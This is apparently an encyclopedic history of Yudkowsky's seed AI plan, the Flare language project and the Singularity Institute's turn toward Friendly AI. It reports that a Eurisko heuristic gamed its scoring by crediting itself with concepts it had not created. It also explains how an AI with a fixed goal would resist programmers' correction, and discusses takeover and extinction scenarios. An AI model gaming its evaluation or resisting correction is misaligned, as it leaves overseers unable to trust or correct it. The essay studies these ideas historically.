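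Yudkowsky gave one argument that the last step would be short. In theory, a program can find any innovation by searching through all possible designs, so a mind that understood both searching and itself should be able to innovate in practice. But there are about 10³⁰ different strings of only 100 bits, and a useful program is vastly longer, so a search works only if something steers it towards good designs. That steering is most of what people mean by creativity, so the argument assumes an ability that the project still had to build.

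### The five levels

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky described a mind as five levels of organisation, each depending on the ones below. The bank program's fault might pass through them like this:

| Level | What it does | In the bank program |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Carries out the basic instructions, as nerve cells do in the brain | Reads the program into memory |
| Sensory modalities | Turn raw data into features, and supply the material for mental images | See a pointer with no check |
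| Concepts | Capture what many experiences have in common, and apply it to new ones | Recognise an "unchecked pointer" |
| Thoughts | Combine concepts into a particular mental image | "A mistyped number would crash this line" |
| Deliberation | Links thoughts together to explain, predict, plan and design | Traces the cause, compares repairs and picks one |

The sensory modality took over the perceptual half of the old domain module. It handled representing and noticing, while understanding and inventing needed concepts, thoughts and deliberation. This made the AI's intelligence depend more on those general levels and less on the modules programmers would supply.

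Yudkowsky argued for so many levels by comparing the mind to a body. Removing a person's heart kills them rather than making them slightly less efficient, because every other organ depends on it. He thought AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build a mind from one organ, such as logic or a network of simulated neurons. He called this "physics envy", the hope that intelligence would have a simple underlying law.

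Evolution could not have built such a system in one go. Yudkowsky gave the hypothetical example of an eye that needs five genes, each occurring independently in 20 per cent of a population. Only 1 individual in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would have all five, so a gene that is useful only alongside the other four would hardly ever help its owner. Each part has to spread for some other reason first. Human designers can plan ahead and put in a crude version of every part at once, so he thought an AI could start out as a "complete but imbecilic mind" and use whatever intelligence it had to help with the rest of its construction.

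That is a good reason to think AI need not repeat human evolution, but a weaker reason to think people can design the parts, since they can know that a mind needs concepts without knowing how to write a program that forms them. Yudkowsky classed neural networks with the methods that researchers liked because they worked on their own, without a larger system around them. "Genericity is not the same as generality," he wrote. Later developments have contradicted this view. Today's strongest AI systems are large neural networks, which acquired their skill with language and code mainly by training on enormous amounts of data. A network may develop specialised parts as it trains, without anyone designing them in advance as the Institute had planned to do.

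### Why the AI would not stop at the human level

More's objection of 1998 was that an AI could reach human intelligence and stay there. Yudkowsky's answer, as the plan gives it, has four steps:

1. An AI near the human level can redesign its own architecture to make it more efficient.
2. The greater efficiency makes the AI more intelligent, so its next redesign is better.
3. Around the human level, a gain in general intelligence brings a sharp gain in programming ability.
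4. The AI's intelligence therefore rises steeply as it approaches the human level, and it passes through that level quickly.

In an earlier post, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would keep redesigning itself until it ran out of available hardware or became intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology, with which it could build more hardware. He thought it very probable that the AI would be able to develop nanotechnology at almost the same time as it became fit to take over leadership of the project. He least wanted a long period with a merely human-equivalent AI, in which case the builders would have to "grit our teeth, go public" and hope for the best.

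Whether recursive self-improvement leads to a steep rise in intelligence depends on how much each redesign adds. Suppose an AI starts at an intelligence of 100 and its first redesign adds 10 points. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the AI goes to 115, then 117.5, and never passes 120. If each redesign instead adds 10 per cent of the AI's current intelligence, the AI is more than ten times as intelligent after 25 rounds. The speed of the rise also depends on how long each round takes, since 25 rounds could last a day or a century.

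Yudkowsky supported the favourable case by comparing AI with evolution. He reasoned that evolution had no intelligence to use in improving itself, so a self-modifying AI would follow a different curve and had no reason to level off in the same places. This is true, but the AI could still level off below the human level, or just above it. His own plan has several examples of self-improvement running out: the shared pool that might be exhausted in two days, the compiler that becomes faster without becoming creative, and Aicore Three, which can rewrite itself but probably lacks the spark. The jump requires a threshold at which the gains stop shrinking, and he put that threshold near the human level.

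His reason was that "Cro-Magnons (us) are better computer programmers than Neanderthals", which he presented as a historical fact. But Neanderthals never had the chance to program, and modern humans lived for tens of thousands of years before any of them did. At most, the comparison suggests that a fairly small biological difference can matter a lot. It cannot show how much each further step in intelligence improves programming, or whether better programming makes for a better mind. The plan relied on *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a page subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", for the shape of the curve.

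The argument is also harder to accept because Yudkowsky thought human programmers would need a worldwide industry and about ten years to build a seed AI, so one more mind of human ability would make little difference. He could answer that an AI would see code directly, which people cannot do, and so would program far better than a person of equal general intelligence. But then the fast jump depends on the source-code module working as he hoped.

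The AI researcher J. S. Hall later argued that people might be able to build a mind equal to their own, and that mind might be able to build another equal to itself, without either being able to improve without limit. After the Institute had become MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key issue was the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The plan of 2000 had depended on these returns, but he still presented them as an open problem and observed that there had been very little attempt to treat Good's argument formally.

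### Eurisko, the proof of concept

The plan had one working precedent, Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI. He also thought it was the only real attempt anyone had made at a whole artificial mind, and found this "oddly comforting" because it meant there was no long history of failure. He saw no such history partly because he counted nearly all the other projects to build intelligent machines, which dated back to the 1950s, as attempts at something less.

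Eurisko grew out of an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician). Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, described how Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics (rules of thumb). One was to look for examples of any new concept. AM arrived at the natural numbers, then addition and multiplication, and then the primes. After about 200 discoveries it began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that were both odd and even, and its share of good ideas fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent. Lenat concluded that heuristics for sets worked poorly for arithmetic. In Eurisko he stored the heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so that the program could experiment on them too.

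Eurisko's most famous success was at Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of one trillion credits. Lenat gave Eurisko descriptions of 146 concepts from the game and had it simulate about 10,000 battles. Most human players built about twenty agile ships with enormous guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In its first battle at the 1981 national championship, it lost fifty ships and destroyed nineteen of its opponent's twenty, which was enough to win. It won the tournament, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules at short notice. They then told Lenat they would discontinue the event if he entered and won a third time.

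Lenat left Eurisko running overnight and read its output each morning, encouraging the ideas that looked fruitful and weeding out mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of its time. He divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and added that neither could have won without the other. He said Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, and that he spotted the rest. A seed AI would have to modify its own mind without such help.

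Lenat also explained why self-improvement had been so hard. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown traced AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. AM made its discoveries by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the Eurisko program, Lenat wrote that this worked so well because Lisp has a deep relationship with mathematics, so a small change to the code for a good mathematical concept often gives another good concept. For example, a routine can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their items one by one. Without the comparison of items, the routine tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number.

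Lisp has no such relationship with heuristics. When Lenat made the same kinds of change to a good heuristic, the result was almost always useless or worse. So he designed a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of separate entries, and a small change then usually produced a rule that at least made sense. Much of Eurisko's ability therefore came from the way Lenat had chosen to describe things. This gives some support to the idea of domain modules, in which people choose the descriptions for each field, but it casts doubt on the final stages of the plan, where the AI was to choose them itself.

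Eurisko, the plan's best example of a seed AI, did make some of its own code more efficient when given concepts about Lisp. Lenat also stored the program's control code where Eurisko could change it, hoping it would make meaningful modifications, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed its inadequate mastery of programming and of how learning works. In another run, one of its new heuristics earned a higher and higher score by entering its own name as the creator of valuable concepts it had not created, which showed that Eurisko's system for judging improvements could be fooled.

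Other researchers were less enthusiastic about the programs. In *Discovery Systems*, an MIT working paper, Haase (1987) wrote that AM's apparent promise "was not borne out" and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. According to LessWrong's article on Eurisko, Lenat had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics for each new field, which led him to begin Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts. By 2002 Yudkowsky was also more guarded, acknowledging that the results were controversial and "may have been mildly exaggerated", though he still thought it a mistake that hardly anyone had reused Eurisko's methods.

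He had complained in 2000 that if Eurisko's code were available, a thousand programmers would be playing with it. Lenat had kept it private, and said in later years that he had no copy. The code resurfaced after his death in August 2023. White_Flame (2023), in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes searching that November for file names printed in Lenat's thesis and finding them in an online archive of Stanford's old computer files. The archive had kept Lenat's directories behind a password while he was alive. Another enthusiast later ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" on a revived version of its original Lisp system. The real test of how much Eurisko did by itself would be to repeat its Traveller victories without Lenat there each morning, and running the program falls far short of that. White_Flame doubted that anyone would extend the code without redesigning it completely.

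### What the design left open

In June 1999 a reader of *Coding a Transhuman AI* asked whether Yudkowsky had started to build the AI it described. In *Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he had been thinking about that a lot, but first had to make sure there would be an internet able to run the AI and programmers able to write it. Seven months later even Chrystalyn, the simplified first version, was "simply an idea". He estimated that turning the idea into a design would take at least a month of thought, and that writing a skeleton program he called SimpleMind would take a month or two.

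The plan did not specify how much computing power the final AI would need. Yudkowsky said the Institute's own machines might be enough, but it might have to rent a supercomputer, or no adequate machine might exist yet. In the last case the team would try the best hardware available, fail, and wait for something better. The team would have had no way to tell from a failed run whether the machine was too slow or the design was wrong. The plan's only proposed test for the spark of creativity was whether the builders saw "flashes of smartness" in a version that had just rewritten itself.

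In the 2002 paper he proposed a rule that an AI problem is "always harder and deeper than it looks", even to someone who has already allowed for the rule. He added that making a design bigger or more complicated would not help, because a mind needs specific kinds of complexity and any other kind is "worse than useless".

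## Flare and the attempt to start building

Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 started with a programming language, Flare, and the Institute did too, launching it as an open-source project in July 2001. The Institute's published record up to 2006 includes no other software project. No working version of Flare is known to exist. The Institute gave it up within about two years, and in 2004 it was still looking for people to write the AI.

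Flare came first in the plan because people could begin on it at once. Writing a programming language takes skill but no theory of intelligence, so volunteers could work on Flare while Yudkowsky designed the AI, and later contributors would have better tools. The plan allowed for using Python instead, but at least one reader got the impression that it depended on Flare. In a mailing-list exchange of 2001 or earlier, Adrian Tymes objected that the plan credited Flare with solving problems, although nobody had published a specification showing how. Atkins replied that only the documents on the Institute's own website were sure to be up to date.

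### Programs that carry notes

In an overview for programmers, the Singularity Institute (2001) described Flare as the first "annotative" language. It would let any programmer or program attach a note to any piece of code or data, and other programs could read the note. To make this possible, Flare would represent everything in XML, a standard format for structured data. XML puts each item between a pair of labels called tags, and items can contain other items, so they form a tree. For example, a record of a person contains a name, arms and legs, and a program contains procedures, which contain statements, which contain variables.

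The Institute's example was a record for a man named Bob. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
<human>
  <name>Bob Smith</name>
  <arms>2</arms>
  <legs>2</legs>
</human>
```

Now suppose that another part of the software, a module named "society", needs to record Bob's social status. Its programmer writes `person%.status = 19`, and Flare adds a branch to the tree:

```
<human>
  <name>Bob Smith</name>
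  <arms>2</arms>
  <legs>2</legs>
  <p-society>
    <status>19</status>
  </p-society>
</human>
```

A routine that counts Bob's limbs looks up "arms" and "legs" by name, so it gets the same answer as before. The new tag marks a "plane", a separate compartment for one module's notes. Code that goes through Bob's ordinary fields does not encounter the status, and a third module could keep its own "status" in its own plane without overwriting the first. A bare list gives less protection, because if a program stores Bob as (Bob Smith, 2, 2) and reads the second item as his number of arms, inserting 19 after the name makes the program read 19 as the number of arms.

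Python already let programmers add new fields to many kinds of object, and the Institute admitted that this looked like Flare's notes. But a note added in Python sits among the object's real fields, where other code may mistake it for one of them, and a Python programmer cannot attach a note to a plain number. In Flare, the 19 in Bob's record could have its own note giving the date somebody entered it.

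Programmers would write in FlareSpeak, which resembled Python, instead of typing the tags. An editor would convert the FlareSpeak into the underlying tree, "FlareCode". According to *Idioms of Flare*, another project document, the editor would never save the FlareSpeak but would generate it afresh each time someone opened a program. One editor could therefore show French keywords and another English ones for the same program. Other planned features included a list of every reference to an object, and "interceptions", procedures that would run whenever code read or changed a particular value.

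The Institute thought annotative programming might replace object-oriented programming, the dominant style of the time, and acknowledged that this was "a big claim". It reasoned that each advance in programming languages had brought them closer to the way people think, and that people naturally make notes about things and act on the notes later.

### How Flare would help an AI read itself

In *Goals of Flare* (2001), the Singularity Institute argued that most programming languages hide a program's structure from other programs. A search tool treats the program's text as a string of characters, and translating it into machine code discards much of what the programmer knew. For example, it is awkward to search text for every place where a program adds three to a number, multiplies the result by nine and stores it under a name ending in "_account". In Flare, a few lines of code could look for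 that pattern in the program's tree.

An AI could use the same access to work on itself, in roughly these steps:

1. A programmer declares a rule for a function, for instance that it must not change anything outside itself.
2. The AI reads the notes on the function's parts to find out what they do.
3. It alters the function's tree directly.
4. It runs the new version, and the interpreter, the program that executes Flare code, raises an error if the function breaks the rule.
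5. It measures the new version on a set of tests, which the programmer has attached to the function as another note.

The AI could also build up knowledge about its code by writing its own notes. In the bank program, the codelet that noticed a missing check could have left a note on the line that needed the check. Flare would have supplied some of the structure that Yudkowsky wanted in a module for source code, but it would not have shown the AI what the program was for. The Institute accepted that most of the meaning of code would remain implicit.

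It also accepted that nine-tenths of self-improving AI, "maybe ninety-seven hundredths", was cognitive science and had little to do with programming languages. It argued that the remaining part mattered most at the start, because a young AI would not be clever enough to decipher machine code, and Flare would spare the AI's builders from becoming compiler specialists. Lenat's trouble with the notation for Eurisko's heuristics gives this some support, but he had overcome it in Lisp.

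### The Lisp programmers' objections

Lisp dates from the late 1950s and represents both programs and data as lists. A Lisp program can therefore take apart and rebuild another program with the same tools it uses on other data. The Institute called Lisp the "traditional king of self-modifying languages", so it had to explain why it didn't simply use Lisp.

Flare was compared with Lisp on the SL4 mailing list before the project had begun. In *Flare vs LISP*, sent in June, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that he had not written Flare up yet. Until then, he said, a programmer could produce a poor imitation of a simple Flare program in Lisp, just as one could write bad C++ in C. His example was the word "sentence", which ought to mean one thing inside a "prison" object and another inside a "speech" object. He said that Lisp lacked the features that C++ and Java have for keeping such names apart. This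 was too strong, because Common Lisp has "packages" that stop one module's names from colliding with another's. But packages do not make a name's meaning depend on the object around it, which Flare was meant to do. *Goals of Flare* states that its author had no experience of Lisp.

In August Conley, a Lisp beginner, asked an online group of Lisp programmers whether Flare might make some AI task easier (*Representing code as XML*, 2001). Most were scornful. One, signing himself glauber, complained that the XML was verbose and cryptic, and that Lisp programmers didn't need a special editor to turn their text into lists. Kaz Kylheku thought the designers had confused a way of printing data with a way of structuring it. He asked what purpose the XML served if the system converted FlareSpeak to XML and then to an internal structure.

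Yudkowsky had already answered that complaint in July, in the discussion of his first Flare announcement. He explained that by XML he meant a tree whose nodes carry information about themselves, and that the angle brackets mattered only when someone saved a program or inspected its internals. When a reader worried about wasted computing time, he replied that the interpreter would run the tree directly, as Lisp did. This answers most of the objection about bulk. It also means that XML added very little to the design, and the Institute itself described the existence of a standard text format as "pure gravy".

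Kylheku had a better objection, about programs that change other programs. A for loop in C has exactly three parts in its heading. If a program working on the tree adds a fourth, it is unclear what the editor should show the programmer. In Lisp the text matches the tree so closely that even a nonsensical tree can be printed and read, which helps the programmer find the mistake. The Institute required every FlareSpeak editor to display any valid program, but an AI experimenting on itself would produce many invalid ones. Eurisko's attempts to change its own control code had always led to bugs. Flare's users would have had to read such failures as raw XML, which the designers had promised to hide.

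Another participant, Erik Naggum, advised Conley to learn Common Lisp well first and look at Flare again if it matured for a few years. He thought people had invented tens of thousands of languages for one or two features that they could have added to an existing one. This was the most practical of the criticisms, because the Institute had almost no staff. Flare's notes and planes were a real idea, but Lisp was available immediately, while Flare needed years of work before anyone could use it for AI. Conley decided that the Institute was perhaps "absurdly ambitious" but had fertile ideas, even if Flare was not one of them.

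### The launch and the cancellation

On 16 July 2001, Yudkowsky pointed programmers to his first notes on the Flare language and stressed that the project had not started (*PROJ: Flare*, Yudkowsky 2001). It had no funding, although the 2000 budget had included a paid Flare developer. A programmer in Atlanta had offered to lead the work part time. Yudkowsky invited other candidates but said that living in Atlanta was a considerable advantage, because meeting in person would reduce how much he had to write before handing over the project. The first interpreter would probably be written in C++, though Perl and Java were possible.

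He warned that a formal launch might be some time away, but it came a week later. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Fwd: flare announcement*, reported that the Institute's board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin, presumably the volunteer from Atlanta, as leader. Myshkin wrote that he was "elated and honored" and hoped that Flare would speed up the AI project. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), on Ray Kurzweil's website, quoted Yudkowsky's view that existing tools for AI were inadequate.

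The Singularity Institute (2001) said on the project's home page that it hoped to write the first line of code in late August. It did not expect Flare to be ready for serious use by the time work on the AI began, in which case its programmers would have to write imitation Flare in Python, at least for the prototype, and switch later. Myshkin answered only to the Institute's board, but Yudkowsky was in charge of the specifications and architecture. The Flare Project listed three other team members, senior architect Mike Li and software engineers Michael Baj and Richard Walker. Yudkowsky presumably wrote *Idioms of Flare*, which has the line "Not written by Dmitriy Myshkin" where an author's name would normally go.

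It is unclear whether the team ever wrote that first line. *Flare Programming Language* (2001), the project's page on SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software, gives a registration date of 20 July 2001 and describes Flare as "a powerful new programming language". The project has no user reviews. The description doesn't prove that the language existed, because the Institute had explained in its overview that it sometimes wrote about Flare in the present tense to avoid the awkwardness of the future tense, and had asked readers to pretend that the document had come through a wormhole.

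Flare was still active in December 2001, when a company gave the project the domain flare.org. Accounts differ on when it ended. According to the 2005 article *Yudkowsky*, the Institute quietly shelved Flare less than a year after the launch, which would mean by the summer of 2002. Timelines, citing a page on the SL4 community's wiki, dates the official cancellation to 2003. Both may be right if work stopped before the Institute formally cancelled the project.

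The 2005 article also gives the only recorded reason for dropping Flare. The Institute's "analysts" had concluded that inventing a new language to solve the problem of AI merely reflected ignorance of the theory behind it. Yudkowsky was the Institute's only official researcher at the time, so the conclusion was probably his. This was a small change of position. The Institute had said in 2001 that up to 97% of the problem lay outside the language, and it had now stopped believing that the language was the place to start. By 2005 it was tentatively planning to write the AI in C++ or Java.

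### Looking for programmers

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. He was also planning a book about rationality that would help attract them, as Timelines records.

A year later the new executive director described the search in the Institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*. Emerson (2004) called the AI "an upcoming software development project" and told supporters that the Institute was not ready to start building it, but was close enough to begin forming a team. The team had two confirmed members so far, including Yudkowsky. The Institute wanted "Singularitarians" with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science, and said that suitable volunteers might be able to start immediately, part time or full time. Emerson referred readers to a page on the SL4 wiki, "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer",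 for the requirements. The 2005 article calls this page a sort of job description and lists it under a slightly different title.

Asking for Singularitarians must have made the search harder. Few people had both kinds of expertise, and fewer also belonged to a movement that existed mostly on a few mailing lists. Without the volunteers and companies of the 2000 plan, the Institute was relying on a core team, and Emerson wrote that it needed "the very best we can find".

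On 1 June 2004, nearly four years after it opened, the Institute named Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, as an associate researcher. He was its second official researcher, after Yudkowsky.

### Staff, money and output

The rest of the staff did not write software. Christian Rovner became volunteer coordinator in September 2002. Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became part-time advocacy director in April 2004 and went full time in August 2005. Emerson's background was in nonprofit management and marketing.

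The Institute's tax returns show how little money it had for programmers. Brandon Reinhart, who had no connection with the Institute, went through its returns for 2002 to 2009 while deciding whether to donate, and reported the results in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). The Institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and by salary from 2006. It took in more than it spent in every year up to 2007, but had only about $32,450 at the end of 2004, roughly what Yudkowsky had once thought would be enough to begin work. The Institute reported a balance of about $95,000 at the start of 2006, but Reinhart found that its figures did not match the previous return and suspected that some $70,000 of spending had been left out.

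Donations were small and came from few people. The donors Emerson thanked for March and April 2004 gave a little over $9,000 in total, assuming the monthly donors gave in both months, and two people gave $8,200 of that. He was also looking for donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards what he called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. A later version of that appeal raised $35,000 in three months, according to the 2005 article. Larger sums came only at the end of the period, when the investor Peter Thiel led a campaign from December 2005 to February 2006 that matched donations up to $100,000.

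The Institute produced mostly writing and publicity with this money. Apart from the design papers, Yudkowsky published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence, in 2003, and an essay on what makes an explanation technical in January 2005. He also wrote chapters for an academic book on global catastrophes. In July 2004, two days before the release of the film *I, Robot*, the Institute launched a website criticising Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The site was widely discussed online. Volunteers gave talks at conferences.

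There is no sign of any code for the AI itself. Reinhart's milestones for 2005 and 2006 were publications, presentations, fundraising and the first Singularity Summit. Members of the team may have tried small programs privately, but the Institute reported none, and in late 2005 it had still not begun "a full-scale implementation effort". Emerson had explained in 2004 that the Institute believed its design for the AI was nearly complete, but would not start building until it had also worked out how to make the AI Friendly.

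## Why getting the goals right came to matter more than building first

Emerson's condition, that the Institute would not build the AI until it knew how to make it Friendly, reversed Yudkowsky's original position. In the late 1990s he believed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out for itself what was right, so its builders only had to finish it. He began to doubt this in 2000 and gave it up in 2002. The fullest account of the change is a series of posts he wrote for *Overcoming Bias* in September 2008, which treat his younger selves as separate people with names like "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001". He wrote the posts from memory because he found his early writing too painful to reread, and documents from the time support some parts of his story better than others.

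### Why a superintelligence would be moral

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument he had held in 1997. He did not know whether life had any meaning. If it had none, no outcome was better than any other, so a person deciding how to act could ignore that possibility and plan as if life had one. People had argued for thousands of years about what the meaning was, so the question was probably too hard for them, and they needed a superintelligence to answer it.

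Yudkowsky's reasoning can be put in symbols, though the notation is not his. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and let G be the good that a superintelligence would do by discovering it. If life has no meaning, building the AI gains and loses nothing, so the expected value of building it is pG + (1 − p) × 0 = pG, which is positive however small p is. When people warned that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, Yudkowsky answered that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right and building the AI was no worse than anything else.

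The argument assumes that a mind that discovers what is right will do it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had not noticed this assumption, because he thought of rightness as something that compels any mind that understands it. He knew the objection that logic alone cannot tell anyone what they ought to do, since an "ought" follows only from another "ought". He replied that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since every real thing comes from another. He also suspected that consciousness depended on undiscovered physics. He thought morality, existence and consciousness were probably linked problems beyond human minds, which gave him more reason to build the AI quickly.

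An exchange on the Extropian list after the first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* came out confirms that he held something like this view at the time. He had written that programmers should make the AI look for correct answers rather than a particular set of answers. Another subscriber, Billy Brown, agreed that no group of people could impose lasting constraints on a mind that rewrote itself, but he called such a mind extremely dangerous and asked why anyone should build it. Brown proposed a tool with a single goal that would stop when it reached that goal and could rewrite other programs but not itself while it was running. It would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but people could have it sooner, and it might help them raise human intelligence before an AI took over the world.

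Yudkowsky answered that a program unable to watch and improve itself would be of little use, and that Eurisko would collapse without those abilities. He argued that somebody would eventually build a seed AI, so the safety question was who would build it and when. He named three people he might trust, including himself, and said he would trust an AI over any of them.

### Goals in the plan of 2000

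Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 left making the AI's goals safe until fairly late. Chrystalyn, the first AI, would have a goal system, but he set no safety requirement for it. The precautions began with the second major release, which would come with the worldwide pool of shared improvements. Yudkowsky thought that with so many self-improving programs interacting, the builders should "at least start thinking about" an accidental jump to superintelligence. He therefore required this release to have an "Interim Goal System", provisional goals that programmers would write by hand. Aicore Three, which would be able to redesign much of itself, would need a safe and fairly complete goal system with almost all the precautions of a real AI.

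The word "Interim" fits his belief that a superintelligence would later find better goals for itself. In the plan's opening pages he wrote that the seed AI would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. The builders needed to give it something sensible to do in the meantime, in case it reached that point early.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky wrote that his strategies up to 2000 took no account of Friendly AI and assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. This is harsher than the evidence warrants. The plan included some precautions, and in it he warned that putting AI into every program could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology, though he declined to say publicly how it might go wrong. He saw dangers in AI below the human level, but much less danger in an AI far above it, which he expected to be wiser than its makers.

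### A backup for the unlikely case

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's first doubt was that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. The obvious reply was that if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people who wanted to live would still have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish. This was a problem for his argument, which was supposed to show that nobody could have a legitimate quarrel over the Singularity.

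Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute and presumably did not want to die. He felt that someone who helped out of altruism should get what he thought he was paying for. He ruled out keeping quiet about the problem, partly because reliable lie detectors might arrive before the Singularity. So he began working out how programmers could write a fallback morality into an AI, in case logic did not supply one.

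With the new doubt included, the expected value of building the AI is pG − (1 − p)L, where p is now the probability that Yudkowsky was right and the AI would do good by itself, G is the gain if he was right, and L is the loss if he was wrong and it killed everyone. This is positive only if L/G is less than p/(1 − p). In the *Rearguard* post, he described being able to admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, building without a fallback is worthwhile only if the loss is less than nine times the gain. At 20 per cent, it has to be less than four times. Yudkowsky did not do this calculation, and he wrote in 2008 that he had seen the doubt as a small hole in an otherwise perfect theory.

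### *Creating Friendly AI*

His work on the fallback became *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a document of about 280 pages. Drexler praised it in its opening pages, as did Goertzel, then the chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI to mean that any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world, including one far beyond the human level, would act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. This ruled out safety measures that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because the AI would outgrow them. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force, so its good behaviour had to come from its own goals.

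He did not try to define good behaviour exactly. His usual short description included ending "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he pointed out that other people would understand this and a young AI would not. Nor could programmers list the right action for every situation. He illustrated this with an imaginary planet where politics is about which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone on the right and the Sinisters want everyone on the left, but both want fewer accidents. A Friendly AI controlling the traffic should choose whichever side causes fewer accidents, even if its programmers belong to the other party.

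Suppose those programmers are Dexters and tell the AI to keep cars on the right. If this instruction is the AI's final goal, accident figures give it no reason to change. It even has a reason to resist a programmer who tries to rewrite the goal, because the rewrite would put cars on the left. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its instructions as uncertain approximations to a goal outside them, an arrangement he called "external reference semantics". The AI would take "keep right" as good evidence of what its programmers were trying to achieve. A rise in accidents or a programmer admitting a mistake would be evidence against the instruction. An AI built this way would want to be corrected, because the correction would bring it closer to its goal.

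This was an advance on the plan of 2000, in which the builders supplied provisional goals. It meant the first version did not have to be perfect. But the part that told the AI what counted as evidence about the goal still had to be right. An AI that took the wrong people's statements as evidence, or misunderstood what they were evidence of, would correct itself in the wrong direction.

Yudkowsky also thought an ideal AI would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a different philosophy, the AI should be able to redesign itself to match. But it should also respect its programmers' intentions, including how much they meant it to depend on them. These aims can conflict, because programmers can't simply correct an AI that is confident enough to overrule them all. Yudkowsky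 presented the independent AI as a vision of perfection and acknowledged that sensitivity to philosophical arguments might make its morality more fragile.

Yudkowsky was optimistic that some of the familiar horror stories would not apply. In one, people ask an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone. He argued that the story frightens people only because they can all tell that the AI's action is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might need no special safeguard. But an AI could understand that people would object and still not care, so the judgement has to be part of its goal as well as its knowledge.

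Throughout the document Yudkowsky expected the Institute to build an AI. He took the theory of mind from *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which the Institute had released a month earlier, and added a goal system to it. The Institute issued separate guidelines recommending design features that other developers might need in the near future. In the policy chapter, he gave a minus sign to regulation and to relinquishment, the voluntary abandonment of a technology, and a plus sign to selective support for some projects. The Institute launched Flare five weeks after the document came out.

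He later thought he had been able to keep the plan because he changed his mind gradually. He went from certainty to a 10 per cent doubt and then to a larger one. At no point was it obvious that he had to drop the old strategy, so he repaired its justification each time. He still intended to start coding as soon as the Institute had the money. In his view, he should have stopped in 2001 and rethought everything that depended on the belief he had just abandoned.

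### The turn of 2002

By his account, Yudkowsky finally stopped because of an idea he had while writing science fiction. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled that *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* had led him to contrast two things that produce designs, human intelligence and natural selection. When a reader named Emil Gilliam suggested that the paper's AI was too much like a human mind, Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would be too hard for people to build because they would not understand it. Then, for a story, he invented a physical device that was neither intelligent nor evolving but still forced certain outcomes. Now that he had three examples, he looked for what they had in common and concluded that each was an "optimization process", something that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

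On this view, a mind needs a model that connects its possible actions to their outcomes, and a separate function that scores the outcomes. Route-planning software similarly has a map and a rule for scoring routes. If someone replaces "shortest" with "most scenic", the software will plan just as competently for a different result, and improving the map will not make it prefer one rule to the other. Yudkowsky now saw that an AI could steer the future toward whatever its scoring function favored, including a universe of paperclips. In 2001 he had not been sure that a superintelligence with such a goal was possible.

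He then looked again at his 1997 design and decided that it would certainly have killed everyone. Insofar as it was coherent, he thought, it would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He did not explain why, but presumably an AI waiting to learn its true purpose would collect whatever is useful for any purpose, and would never stop if there were no true purpose to find.

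In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he refused to tell himself he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also refused to excuse himself for having no code ready to run, because he had fully intended to write it. He decided to say that he was not ready. He thought this was hard in his field, where people respected a researcher who had code, or who would have it as soon as someone paid for it, but had no place for one who intended to build a general AI and admitted that he did not yet know how. His new rule was that he would not proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". He compared proceeding without that knowledge to relying on clever arguments to step on ground that might hide a landmine.

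### How well the documents support his account

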